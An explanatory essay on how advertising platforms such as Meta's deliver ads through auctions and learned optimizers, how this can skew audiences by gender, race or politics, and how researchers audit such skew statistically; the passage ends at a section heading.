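# Discrimination by Advertising and Ranking Algorithms That Nobody Asked For

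## How an advertising platform decides who sees an ad

Skewed ad delivery is a mismatch between the people an advertiser asks an online platform to reach and the people the platform shows the ad to. In *Discrimination through optimization*, for example, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) targeted Facebook ads for lumber jobs at both men and women, but the audience they reached was 90% male. Facebook's software picked that audience, within the limits the researchers had set, partly by predicting who would respond.

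Such mismatches matter most for jobs, housing and credit, where US law prohibits discrimination in advertising and people who never see an offer may never hear of it. Most of the research concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta has described how its system works in a white paper, help pages and developer manuals, so the main steps are public, although the code and data are not.

### What the advertiser submits

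An ad goes through two stages, creation and delivery, and the advertiser controls only the first. During creation, the advertiser writes a headline and text, adds an image or video and a link, and then chooses who may see the ad, which is called targeting. Meta's general targeting options include age, gender, location, language and interests. An advertiser can also upload a list of its own customers or ask for people who resemble them. Only people in the targeted audience should see the ad, but none of them is guaranteed to see it.

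The advertiser also picks a campaign objective, the result it wants the platform to maximize. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes two common ones. Under a reach objective, the platform tries to show the ad to as many of the targeted people as it can. Under a conversion objective, it tries to get as many people as possible to do something, such as click through to a website. (Meta's own menu treats clicks and sales as separate objectives.) This choice affects who sees the ad. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a manual page for developers, says the platform uses the goal "to decide which people get your ad". An advertiser who asks for app installations gets an audience of people likely to install apps. If the advertiser doesn't choose a delivery goal, Meta sets one based on the objective.

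Finally, the advertiser sets a budget for the day or for the whole campaign, and a rule for spending it. The complete order can be short. A sample campaign in Meta's *Advantage Campaign Budget*, another manual page, consists of little more than a traffic objective, a daily budget of $1,000 and an instruction to bid automatically. Such an order doesn't specify what mix of people should see the ad.

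### The auction for one free space

Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who, among the people the advertiser targeted, does see the ad. It happens one space at a time. When a viewer, meaning a person on the platform who may see an ad, scrolls towards an empty slot, the platform gathers the ads whose targeting includes that viewer and runs an auction among them. The winner is the ad with the highest "total value", for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give this formula:

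total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's estimate of how likely this viewer is to click, or to take whatever other action the advertiser's objective calls for. Multiplying the two gives the amount that showing the ad once should bring in on average. If an advertiser pays $2 for a click and the ad has a 3% chance of getting one, that amount is 6 cents. The platform then adds a score for ad quality.

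Machine-learning models predict both how likely a viewer is to act on an ad and the ad's quality. According to Meta's white paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the action-rate models learn from behaviour such as clicking on ads, engaging with pages and installing apps. The quality models learn from people hiding an ad and from signs such as sensational language. Instagram tells its viewers that the models may also use their activity outside Meta's services. It also tells them that the highest bidder does not always win. A low bid can beat a higher one if the models predict that the viewer will like the first ad and ignore the second.

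Meta generally sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf, viewer by viewer, from the advertiser's budget. In the simplest option described in Meta's *Bid Strategy*, Meta looks for the cheapest results and raises the bid when it needs to, and the advertiser has no control over the cost of each result. An advertiser who wants more control can cap the bid or set a target for the average cost per result, though Meta does not guarantee to meet the target. Meta can still bid any amount below a cap. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula, including the bid, and add that the advertiser never learns what Meta bid for any one viewer.

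The optimizer is the learned system that makes these choices by maximizing predicted value. In practice, it does not follow the formula exactly. Ali and colleagues point out that platforms also avoid showing a viewer the same advertiser's ads in quick succession and spread a budget over the day so that it does not run out early. The platforms do not document how these adjustments work.

Other platforms share Meta's basic design. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* explains that its auction ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, and LinkedIn computes a relevance score from an ad's predicted performance.

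### A worked auction

Suppose an employer's job ad bids $2 a click. The platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click on it, and gives it a quality score of 0.01 for everyone. Its total value is then

- for a man, 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07
- for a woman, 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05

If the only competing ad in each auction is worth 0.06 to the platform regardless of who sees it, the job ad wins only when the viewer is a man. Its audience is then entirely male because the platform's predicted click rates for men and women differ by one percentage point.

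In this example, the employer would have to bid about $1.67 a click to match the rival for a man and $2.50 for a woman. *Toward controlling discrimination in online ad auctions*, which models auctions where bids depend on the type of viewer, notes that Google and Facebook use variants of the second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up. Clicks from men are therefore cheaper, and an optimizer set to buy the cheapest clicks will buy from men first. It will buy from women only if it still has money after the cheaper opportunities run out.

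A single rival with a fixed value is an extreme case. If the rival's value is instead equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.10, the job ad wins 70% of its auctions for men and 50% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, 70 of every 120 showings go to men, so the audience is 58% male. This imbalance is milder than the one in the predictions, which favour men by three to two.

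Real auctions have many bidders, however, and the job ad must beat all of them at once. If each rival's value is drawn independently from the same range, the chance of winning is 0.7 multiplied by itself once per rival for a man, and 0.5 multiplied by itself in the same way for a woman. The imbalance then grows quickly:

| Rivals in each auction | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Male share of audience |
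|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| 2 | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% | 84% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 97% |

An auction gives the whole slot to the top-ranked ad, however narrow the margin, so a small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in who sees the ad. The size of that difference depends on the competition, and each additional competing ad multiplies the odds in favour of men by 1.4.

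The example's simplifications mostly make the split too clean. A real optimizer predicts a click rate for each person, and many women will have a higher predicted rate than many men. The values of competing ads also vary with the viewer, which can push the result in either direction. But the platform can produce the skew without holding any view about men and women, even if 3% and 2% are exactly the right click rates. If those rates are wrong, for instance because the models were trained on data from too few women, the skew can appear without any real difference in interest. Meta acknowledges that its models might over- or under-predict a group's interest, and that people's real preferences may reflect past injustice.

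The campaign objective also affects who sees the ad. If the employer had chosen reach, it would have been paying for the ad to be shown rather than clicked, so the two click rates would in principle have dropped out of the first term. The audience could still be skewed, because the quality score could differ between viewers and rivals could bid more for women than for men.

### Skew, and the ways it can arise

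Skew is a difference in group shares, either between the people who saw an ad and a baseline chosen for comparison, or between the audiences of two ads. In the one-rival version of the example, half the people online are male, so an audience that is 58% male has a skew of eight percentage points. Skew does not by itself imply wrongdoing or a violation of the law. Ali and colleagues use the word in this neutral way, and they treat skewed audiences for cosmetics or bodybuilding ads as a different matter from skewed audiences for job or housing ads.

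The size of a skew also depends on whether one counts impressions or reach. An impression is one showing of an ad, while reach is the number of different people who saw it. If a platform shows an ad ten times to one man and once each to ten women, half of the impressions went to men, but only one of the eleven people reached was a man. A job seeker gains little from seeing the same vacancy a tenth time.

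An advertiser can produce a skewed audience directly, through targeting. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, bought housing ads on Facebook and used its targeting menu to exclude people with certain "ethnic affinities". Anyone who could read the ad order could see the exclusion. Facebook responded with restrictions, and a 2019 settlement with civil rights organizations added more. Advertisers of jobs, housing and credit can no longer target by age or gender, target a location with a radius of less than 15 miles, or target people who resemble their existing customers.

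These rules constrain advertisers but do not change the auction. The lumber ads reached a skewed audience even though their targeting was neutral. Meta concedes that competition between ads and differences in what people do on the platform can affect who sees an ad, even when the targeting options and the inputs to its models look neutral. It gives the example that if women show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in the field, delivering ads based on interest may perpetuate that disparity.

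Meta has committed to finding and removing inputs such as gender and race from its prediction models for job, housing and credit ads in the United States and Canada. Removing them can still leave proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about protected ones, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city. Imana and colleagues report that Meta itself infers race from surname and zip code when it estimates the racial make-up of an audience. A model that predicts clicks from thousands of traces of past behaviour has many proxies available, without anyone having to add them on purpose.

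A skewed audience can have several causes that look alike to an outsider. In their study of job ads, Imana and colleagues separate the advertiser's targeting, the platform's optimization, the advertiser's choice of objective, and factors neither party controls, such as more men being online that day or competitors bidding more for women.

The earliest studies could not separate the platform's role from the advertiser's. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney searched for 2,184 personal names. On the Reuters website, 60% of one background-check company's ads for names given mostly to black babies contained the word "arrest", against 48% for names given mostly to white babies. The company maintained that it had given Google the same ad text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta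 ran simulated job-seekers through Google's ad system. Ads for "$200k+" executive jobs appeared 1,852 times to the male profiles and 318 times to the female ones. A repeat two months later was inconclusive because the ads had almost vanished, and the researchers could not say whether Google, the advertiser or the interaction between them had caused the original gap.

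## Stating what each party asked for

To call a skew in an ad's audience a failure, someone has to show that the audience differs from what a particular party wanted, and advertisers rarely write that down in full. The targeting for the lumber ads included both men and women, but the order didn't specify the proportion of each.

A principal is any party whose instructions or interests the optimizer should serve. An ad has four principals: the advertiser, the platform, the viewer, and the public, which acts through law. They want different things and leave different kinds of evidence of what they want.

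### Where to look for each party's intent

The advertiser leaves the clearest record because it has to fill in an order. But the order has room for little more than targeting, an objective and a budget, so evidence of any wider purpose has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract, an email or a published goal. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe recruitment ads they ran with the City of Detroit in 2018. City officials wanted applicants who represented the residents they would serve, but also wanted to spend the money on the most likely prospects. The team left gender out of the targeting for the sake of representation, but the targeting didn't specify how much of one goal to give up for the other.

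A few advertisers set a numerical target for the makeup of their audience. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes work with a state agency that wanted an audience half male and half female, to match the state's population. A target like this, set before the campaign starts, is much better evidence of what the advertiser wanted than a complaint made afterwards, because an advertiser can easily decide that it wanted balance only after seeing an unbalanced audience.

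We can infer the platform's intent partly from its published policies and partly from how it earns money. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) quotes the line "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions" from Facebook's guide for advertisers. Braun and Schwartz describe the product as a bundle of space on people's screens and an algorithm that picks the screens. Better matches bring more clicks for the advertiser, more revenue for the platform and fewer irritated viewers. So the platform generally intends uneven delivery. But in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to bring the make-up of each housing ad's audience closer to that of the people eligible to see it, and it later did the same for job and credit ads. Skewed delivery of a housing ad can therefore go against the platform's own commitments as well as the advertiser's wishes.

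Viewers never tell the platform what they want to see, so it infers their wishes from behaviour such as clicks. Clicks are decent evidence of a momentary reaction but poor evidence of a considered wish. A nurse who never clicks on ads might still want to know about a better-paid post nearby, and if the platform never shows her the vacancy, she can't react in a way that would correct its prediction. Of the four principals, the viewer has the weakest record of what they wanted, and audits of ad delivery mostly leave it out.

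The law's intent is public, but it consists mostly of prohibitions and sets no target for an ad's audience. Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, bars job ads that prefer one sex or race, with an exception for qualifications the job really requires. It does not specify how many women should see an ad. The law provides even less guidance on political ads. American broadcasters must offer rival candidates airtime on equivalent terms, but that rule does not cover online platforms.

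### Which baseline

The baseline is the set of group shares that an auditor compares delivery with, and there are at least five candidates. The choice matters a great deal. In an invented example, a haulage firm advertises driving jobs to every adult in a town. The ad reaches 1,000 people, once each, and 450 of them are women.

| Baseline | Women's share | The ad's audience, at 45% women |
|---|---|---|
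| Equal shares | 50% | 5 points short |
| Adults in the town | 52% | 7 points short |
| Eligible audience, as the settlement defines it | 55% | 10 points short |
| People online while the ad ran | 45% | no skew |
| Holders of the required licence | 30% | 15 points over |

The same delivery shortchanges women, treats them fairly or favours them, depending on the row.

The figure for the eligible audience needs some explanation. Imana and colleagues, in their evaluation of the settlement, give the definition: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past thirty days. Each person then counts in proportion to how many ads they saw:

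eligible ratio for a group = ad impressions received by the group's eligible members ÷ ad impressions received by all eligible people

Suppose the town has 36,000 eligible women who saw 220 ads each and 24,000 eligible men who saw 270 each. Women are 60% of the eligible audience but received 55% of the impressions (7.92 million of 14.4 million). The weighting lowers the standard by five percentage points because women in this town scroll less.

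Each baseline suits a different purpose. Population share suits a public agency with a duty to everyone, although it includes people no delivery algorithm could reach because they are not on the platform. The eligible audience is convenient for a platform, which has the data, and it roughly matches who would see an ad if its content made no difference. The people online during the campaign are the fairest baseline for judging the platform's minute-by-minute choices. But platforms also decide when to spend a budget, and this baseline hides any skew that comes from spending it at hours when more men are online. The share of qualified people fits employment law best, if someone can define "qualified" without carrying over old exclusions.

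In their audit of job ads, Imana and colleagues nest three of these groups: the people targeted, those among them who are qualified, and those among the qualified who are online. They expect a fair platform to deliver an ad to an audience that matches the last group. Outsiders can't observe that group's make-up, so the researchers run two ads for which it is the same and compare their audiences. This avoids having to measure a baseline, but a gap between the audiences shows only that the ads' content affected delivery, not which audience, if either, somebody wanted.

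The baseline has to follow from the intent at issue, so I would not look for a single correct one. The auditor should choose it before seeing the results.

### Clicks and an even audience

Many employers would like as many clicks as possible and also a reasonably even audience, but these wishes can conflict. In the auction from the previous section, showing the job ad once costs about 5 cents whoever sees it, and men click 3% of the time against 2% for women. With $100, the employer can buy 2,000 impressions, which bring 60 clicks if they all go to men and 50 if half go to women.

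One can argue that the optimizer followed its instructions if it delivered the 60. The employer picked clicks from a menu, the platform's manual stated that the goal would affect who got the ad, and the employer received the most clicks its money could buy. A more accurate model would not have helped because, as Corpus and Koenecke note, drawing on earlier work, equal delivery lowers the total response when groups respond at different rates, even if every prediction is perfect. On this view, the employer had an unstated wish that would have reduced its clicks by a sixth, and the platform had no reason to guess at it.

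The opposing argument starts from the rest of the order, in which the employer chose to target both sexes. That choice would be strange if the employer didn't mind one sex dropping out of the audience. It couldn't ask for a balanced audience explicitly, because the order has no field for the audience's make-up and US job advertisers can no longer target by gender. Clicks were only a stand-in for good applicants. Only the platform sees the predictions and sets the bids, and it decides what "maximize clicks" means in practice.

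Both arguments seem reasonable to me, and rereading the order won't show which is right. A better test is to run the ad again with a reach objective, where the advertiser asks only for the ad to be shown to as many people as possible. If the skew disappears, the request for clicks probably explains it, but if the skew persists, that request can't be the whole explanation. When Imana and colleagues tried this with job ads on Facebook, the skew shrank but mostly persisted, so each side seems to be partly right.

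A single reach ad can still skew towards men when rivals bid more for women, so the experiment needs two ads, run at the same time and targeted at the same audience. Because both face the same rivals, any difference in who sees them must come from something about the ads.

### A campaign that wanted the other party's voters

Political ads are a cleaner test of the advertiser's intent because qualifications aren't at issue and hardly any law applies. A campaign may want to persuade people who support the other side. In 2019 Ali and four of the five colleagues behind the lumber ads acted as such an advertiser, spending about $13,700 on Facebook. They ran ads for Bernie Sanders, a Democratic presidential candidate, and for the Republican Donald Trump, mostly copied from the campaigns' own, as well as a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote.

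Facebook reports where an ad's viewers live but not how they vote, so the team used North Carolina's public voter records to infer each viewer's party from location. They uploaded a list of Democrats from one half of the state's media regions and Republicans from the other half. They also uploaded lists with the regions swapped. They ran all the ads at the same time, with the same budgets and the same objective, traffic (clicks). Democrats made up about 69% of the audience for the Sanders ad, 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad.

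Delivery was also skewed when the team asked for reach instead of clicks, so the skew was not simply a result of Facebook pursuing the clicks they had requested. They used the reach objective in all their other experiments except a test on political donors. Facebook lets advertisers target people it labels as likely to engage with liberal or with conservative political content, and the team targeted roughly equal numbers of each. In one comparison, the Sanders ad went to an audience that was more than 60% liberal, and the Trump ad to one that was 25% liberal. A skew in the same direction appeared in every version they tried, and it tended to be stronger when the targeted audience was small. The team never ran the same ad to the same audience under both objectives, so the audit doesn't show how much the request for clicks added to the skew.

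To check whether the optimizer had simply learned that liberals reacted better to the Sanders ads, the team made three ads that looked identical, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. When Facebook's automated crawler visited the linked page, it received a copy of Trump's website, Sanders's website or a neutral one, depending on the ad. Anyone else who clicked landed on a government voting site. Viewers couldn't tell the ads apart, yet delivery still followed the politics of the hidden page. Reaching a given number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much when the hidden page was Sanders's as when it was Trump's. I think this is the strongest result in the audit because it shows the system sorting viewers by its own classification of the ad, regardless of how they reacted to it.

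If a campaign targets only the other side's supporters, the political mix of its audience can't skew, and the optimizer's effect shows up in the price instead. On the first day of one run aimed at conservatives, the Sanders ad cost $15.39 per thousand impressions and reached 4,772 people, while the Trump ad cost $10.98 and reached 7,588. The neutral ad cost almost the same for liberals ($12.07) as for conservatives ($12.65). In a week-long run with a limit of one showing per person, the Sanders ad reached 17,964 conservatives, 18% fewer than the Trump ad's 21,792. Reaching the first thousand conservatives with the Sanders ad cost about $10, but after it had reached 10,000, the next thousand cost about $37. For liberals, the figures were $5 and $15.

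So Facebook accepted the order but delivered less of it, at a higher price. A real campaign would have had trouble noticing, because its reports don't show what a rival paid.

One result doesn't fit the others: the three ads reached similar audiences when the team built its lists from records of political donors, again with clicks as the objective. The team suggests that Facebook knew too little about these people to predict what they would find relevant, but donors would presumably be easier to classify than ordinary voters, and the team didn't test this explanation. The study also covers only the team's own ads, which were for two candidates and had small budgets. The skews were similar when the team repeated the tests with a second account, with budgets from $10 to $100, and with the ads running separately. Small budgets are also typical, as the team cites an analysis in which 82% of political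 ads on Facebook had cost less than $100.

It is less clear whether viewers lost anything. The team also cites research in which seeing messages from politicians they opposed seemed to make people more partisan. Voters may not share an opposing campaign's interest in reaching them.

### When the advertiser orders a comparison

Advertisers sometimes ask for information instead of an audience. They do this through an A/B test, in which the platform runs two versions of an ad and reports which did better. In its guide *Ads and Commerce*, Meta advises changing only one variable per test, because this "helps determine the most likely cause of difference in performance". But the delivery system may also change who sees each version, which marketing researchers call divergent delivery.

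This happens even though the platform first splits the targeted people at random into two halves, one eligible for version A and the other for version B. Within each half, the optimizer then picks whom to show the ad to, based on how well that version suits them. As a result, the people who see version A are not comparable to those who see version B, even though the two halves are.

Showing two versions of an ad to different audiences can reverse the result of comparing them. Suppose keen viewers click on version A 12% of the time and version B 10% of the time, while everyone else clicks on A 3% of the time and B 2% of the time. Version A is better with both groups. But if the optimizer shows A to an audience that is one-fifth keen and B to one that is three-fifths keen, A gets a click rate of 4.8% and B gets 6.8%, so the advertiser wrongly concludes that B is the better ad.

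The Detroit recruiters ran into the problem when they tested 14 ads, including two for local charities as controls, on 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer, which had a man in the foreground. Counted by impressions, the women's shares in Braun and Schwartz's data work out to about 58% and 48%, a gap about twice as wide. The city had hoped to use the results for flyers and for posters at job fairs, but no optimizer would choose the readers there, so the comparison was close to useless for that purpose. Adjusting for gender would not have fixed the test, because gender is only the part of the imbalance that an advertiser can see.

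An advertiser who only wants to know which version of an ad will do better on the same platform has much less reason to complain about divergent delivery, because the same optimizer will deliver the winner. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) makes this defence and calls divergent delivery "intentional". Four of its five authors work for Meta. The defence is fair for such advertisers, but many people who ordered these tests wanted a randomized comparison. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that relied on such tools and found that most wrongly presented them as randomized experiments.

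Burtch and colleagues also have the most evidence on whether asking for reach removes the skew. They examined 181,890 A/B tests from 2025, comparing the people who saw each version on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age and gender, and on 72 numbers that Meta's ad system uses to summarize a person. In 22% of these comparisons, the gap exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Many tests used different targeting or budgets for each version, so the team also looked only at tests with matching settings. Among those, gaps that large appeared in 14.4% of comparisons when the objective was conversions and in 5.1% when it was awareness, the category that includes reach. The advertiser's request evidently accounts for a good part of the divergence.

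The team then kept only awareness tests with a single still image per version and almost no repeat showings. This left three tests, and a search through two further years added 17. The team found no evidence of imbalance in these 20 tests, or in a separate test that a team member had run with five images and a reach objective.

This is evidence against the idea that a platform's optimizer skews the audience of every ad. Braun and Schwartz had called claims that particular settings ensure balance "at best, conjecture", citing an earlier study that used the reach setting and still got unbalanced audiences. Burtch and colleagues attribute that imbalance to another setting, which let Meta choose where each ad appeared, such as on Instagram or Facebook.

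But 20 tests are few, and the filters required only that the images differ, not that they be likely to appeal to different people. If everyone likes two pictures equally, an optimizer has no basis for showing them to different audiences. The political audit used ads designed for opposite camps, and it found a skew with a reach objective and a limit of one showing per person. Burtch and colleagues advise outside experimenters to distrust a test if age or gender differs even modestly between versions, and they warn that passing this check does not guarantee balance on characteristics the advertiser cannot see.

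## Measuring who saw the ad

An outside auditor gets the same report as any paying advertiser. The report gives an ad's totals, broken down by a few characteristics, but doesn't list the viewers. How hard it is to measure a skew therefore depends largely on which characteristics the platform reports.

Gender is easy to measure on Facebook because its reports divide the people an ad reached into men, women and "uncategorized". In *Discrimination through optimization*, the uncategorized group never made up more than about 1% of the people an ad reached. The researchers needed only large audiences that didn't overlap, so they generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 people. A script then collected the delivery figures every two minutes.

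Race is harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it. In 2021 LinkedIn didn't report gender either. But both platforms reported where an ad's viewers were, so auditors can use location as a proxy for race or gender, as researchers did for party in the study of political ads.

### Reading race or gender from a map

North Carolina publishes its voter register, which records each voter's name, address, gender, age and race. An auditor can therefore pick Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, and upload both groups as a single audience. If all the Black voters come from Raleigh and all the white voters from Charlotte, a viewer in Raleigh is presumably Black.

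Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, used this design to compare how Meta delivered ads for public and for-profit colleges. In an earlier study of LinkedIn, the same researchers took men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half.

The auditor then runs the experiment again with the assignment flipped:

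| Audience | Raleigh | Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Black voters | White voters |
| Flipped | White voters | Black voters |

Flipping separates the effect of race from that of location, which paired ads run at the same time to the same audience do not do. Suppose one of two colleges is better known in Raleigh, so people there click on its ad more often, whatever their race. Its ad will appear to skew towards Black viewers in the original audience and towards white viewers in the flipped one. If race contributes *r* percentage points to the gap between the ads and location contributes *g*, the gaps measured in the two runs will be roughly *r* + *g* and *r* − *g*, which average to *r*. Gaps of 9 and 3 points, for example, would mean that race accounts for 6 points and location for 3.

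Auditors also repeat the experiment on new people, because the platform may have learned from the first run who responds. In the education audit, each audience was a new random sample of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. The 2019 Facebook study used 400,000 of each, and the register did not contain enough voters in the right regions to make many separate audiences that large.

In the 2019 study, about 10% of deliveries went to people outside the chosen regions, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved. The researchers couldn't infer these viewers' race. The proportion was similar whatever the ad was for, so these deliveries probably didn't create a gap between ads. If a Raleigh voter sees an ad while visiting Charlotte, the auditor will count that person in the wrong group. If such mistakes are equally common for both ads, they make a real gap look smaller.

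LinkedIn's losses were much larger. Imana and colleagues report that 31–43% of their ads' impressions had no county, because LinkedIn gave no count for counties with fewer than three viewers. One ad, for delivery drivers at Domino's, received 806 impressions. The team could infer that 241 went to men and 233 to women, so women received 49% of the impressions it could classify. Women's true share could be anywhere from 29%, if all the missing impressions went to men, to 70%, if they all went to women.

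Neither extreme is likely. The researchers assume that men and women are spread evenly across the state's counties and reason that the missing impressions don't significantly distort their conclusions. But LinkedIn's rule can also exaggerate a gap, because when an ad reaches fewer women, more of the counties the auditor drew women from fall below three viewers and disappear from the report.

### Whether the gap could be chance

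Suppose two paired ads each reach 1,000 people. Women are 55% of the first ad's audience and 48% of the second's. Even two identical ads would rarely reach exactly the same share of women, so the auditor has to work out how large a gap chance could produce. The usual method is a Z-test for a difference of proportions:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares of women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and s is the share of women in both audiences combined. The expression after the division sign is the standard error, which measures the typical size of a gap due to chance. In this example:

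- combined share = (550 + 480) ÷ 2,000 = 0.515
- standard error = √(0.515 × 0.485 × 0.002) = 0.0224
- Z = 0.07 ÷ 0.0224 = 3.13

If the platform delivered both ads the same way, Z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. A Z of 3.13 is therefore statistically significant by the usual standard. An auditor who predicts the direction of the skew in advance can use a lower threshold of 1.64, as the education audit did.

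A confidence interval better shows how big the skew might be. The 95% interval for this gap runs from 2.6 to 11.4 percentage points, so the skew could be trivial or serious. The 2019 study put a 99% interval around each ad's share and emphasized pairs of ads whose intervals didn't overlap. This rule is cautious because a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. If the two ads had reached 55% and 50% women, their 95% intervals would overlap, but the difference would still be significant (Z = 2.24).

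Testing many pairs of ads makes a false alarm more likely. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 26% even if no ad is skewed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It tests the most significant result at 5% divided by six, the next at 5% divided by five, and so on, stopping at the first result that misses its threshold. The 2019 study used Bonferroni and the education audit used Holm, and their significant results remained significant after correction.

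A similar problem arises if an auditor watches the figures come in and stops the run as soon as Z crosses the threshold. Setting the length of the run in advance avoids this. The education ads each ran for a full day.

The test also assumes that each viewer is an independent draw, which is harder to guarantee. If the 1,000 deliveries in the example were impressions, and each person saw the ad four times, each share would be based on only 250 people and Z would fall to 1.57. Counting reach instead of impressions solves this. Some people may still see both ads, but that mostly makes the test too cautious, because a person who sees both adds the same to each audience. As Imana and colleagues point out, only the platform knows who saw each ad, so an outsider can't check for this overlap.

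The optimizer can create a subtler kind of dependence. If a few men happen to click on an ad in its first hour, the platform may show it to hundreds more men. The formula would count each of those men as separate evidence, even though they all saw the ad because of the same few clicks. Repeating the whole experiment on new people helps more reliably than running more ads to a larger audience, because the same accident is unlikely to happen every time.

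### When the test finds nothing

Failing to find a skew is weak evidence that none exists unless the sample is large. With only 100 viewers per ad, the gap between 55% and 48% would give a Z of 0.99. An auditor needs roughly 1,600 viewers per ad to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, and about 9,800 for a gap of 2 points.

The education audit had at least 1,500 viewers per ad, so it could usually detect a skew of 5 points or so. Some of the LinkedIn comparisons were much smaller. In one, the team could infer gender for only 305 impressions of one ad and 358 of the other. Even if those were all different people, a true gap of 5 points would have produced a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The LinkedIn audit mostly found no significant skew, which suggests there were no very large skews, but it could have missed modest ones.

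An auditor who finds no significant difference should report the confidence interval, because the same finding could come with an interval of −1 to 1 points or one of −5 to 11 points.

### Inferring race from a name and address

Only a few US states record race in public voter registers. Elsewhere, auditors often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from the racial make-up of people with the same surname and of the area where the person lives.

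In an invented example, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the odds of being Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, so BISG would give this person a 67% probability of being Black. An auditor building an audience has to put each person in one group or another, so they label as Black everyone whose probability is above a threshold, such as 50%.

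These labels can be very inaccurate. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) compared them with the recorded race of 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of the people BISG labelled Black at the 50% threshold, about 50% were Black and 47% were white. Of those it labelled white, 82% were white and 14% were Black. BISG seems to overestimate the probability that these voters are Black, because if its probabilities were accurate, more than half of the people above the 50% threshold would be Black. The paper recommends that auditors measure the error rates again for each place they study.

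They then work through an example of how such errors affect an audit. An auditor targets 30,000 people, half labelled Black and half labelled white. In fact, 9,621 are Black and 19,460 are white. Each ad reaches 6.5% of the audience. If neither ad is skewed, each reaches 975 people with each label. The auditor thinks half of the viewers are Black when the true share is a third, but this mistake affects both ads equally, so the measured gap is correctly zero.

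Now suppose the platform shows the first ad to Black people at 0.87 times the normal rate and to everyone else at 1.13 times the normal rate, but still delivers the second ad evenly. The auditor has predicted the direction of the difference, so the threshold for Z is 1.64.

| How the auditor knows race | Black share, first ad | Black share, second ad | Gap | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
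| BISG, ignoring errors | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2.2 points | 1.39 |
| BISG, corrected | 27.6% | 33.1% | 5.5 points | 3.73 |

An auditor who ignores the labelling errors would miss a skew that would be easy to detect with data on people's true race. Half of the people labelled Black are not Black. The platform shows the first ad less often to Black people and more often to others, so the two effects almost exactly cancel out within that group. The ad reaches 976 of them, compared with 975 if there were no skew. Nearly all the remaining evidence of skew comes from the people labelled white, of whom the ad reaches 1,065.

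The researchers prove that, in their model, errors like these can hide or shrink a skew but never exaggerate one. The model assumes that delivery depends on people's true race. If the platform instead favoured certain postcodes, which BISG also uses to infer race, the racial skew might look larger than it is.

Their correction works backwards from the two counts that the platform reports for the first ad. The auditor already has an estimate of how many people under each label are Black. That leaves two unknowns, the delivery rate *R* and the skew *S*, and two equations:

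976 = *R* × [7,466 × *S* + 7,534 × (2 − *S*)]

1,065 = *R* × [2,156 × *S* + 12,844 × (2 − *S*)]

The first line covers the people labelled Black, of whom 7,466 are Black and 7,534 are not. The second covers those labelled white. Solving the equations gives *R* = 0.065 and *S* = 0.87, and therefore an estimated 544 Black and 1,429 white viewers. The same calculation for the second ad gives the bottom row of the table.

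The corrected gap is a better estimate of the size of the skew, but the corrected Z seems much too high. The correction makes the gap about 2.5 times as large, but it should also magnify the chance variation in the counts by about the same factor, leaving Z near 1.4. Z rises to 3.73 only because the formula treats the estimated counts as if the auditor had observed them. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only the expected error and left its variance to future work. They also tested the correction only in simulations, where they knew the true skew.

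More data or better race labels would be safer. With 10,000 people targeted, an auditor who ignored the labeling errors missed skews with *S* between about 0.74 and 0.92, which an auditor who knew people's true race would have found. With 60,000 targeted, the range of missed skews shrank to 0.90–0.97. Raising the BISG threshold to 90% also helps, but it excludes everyone whose name and address are weak evidence of race, so the auditor needs to start with a longer list of people.

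### What audits cost and what platforms withhold

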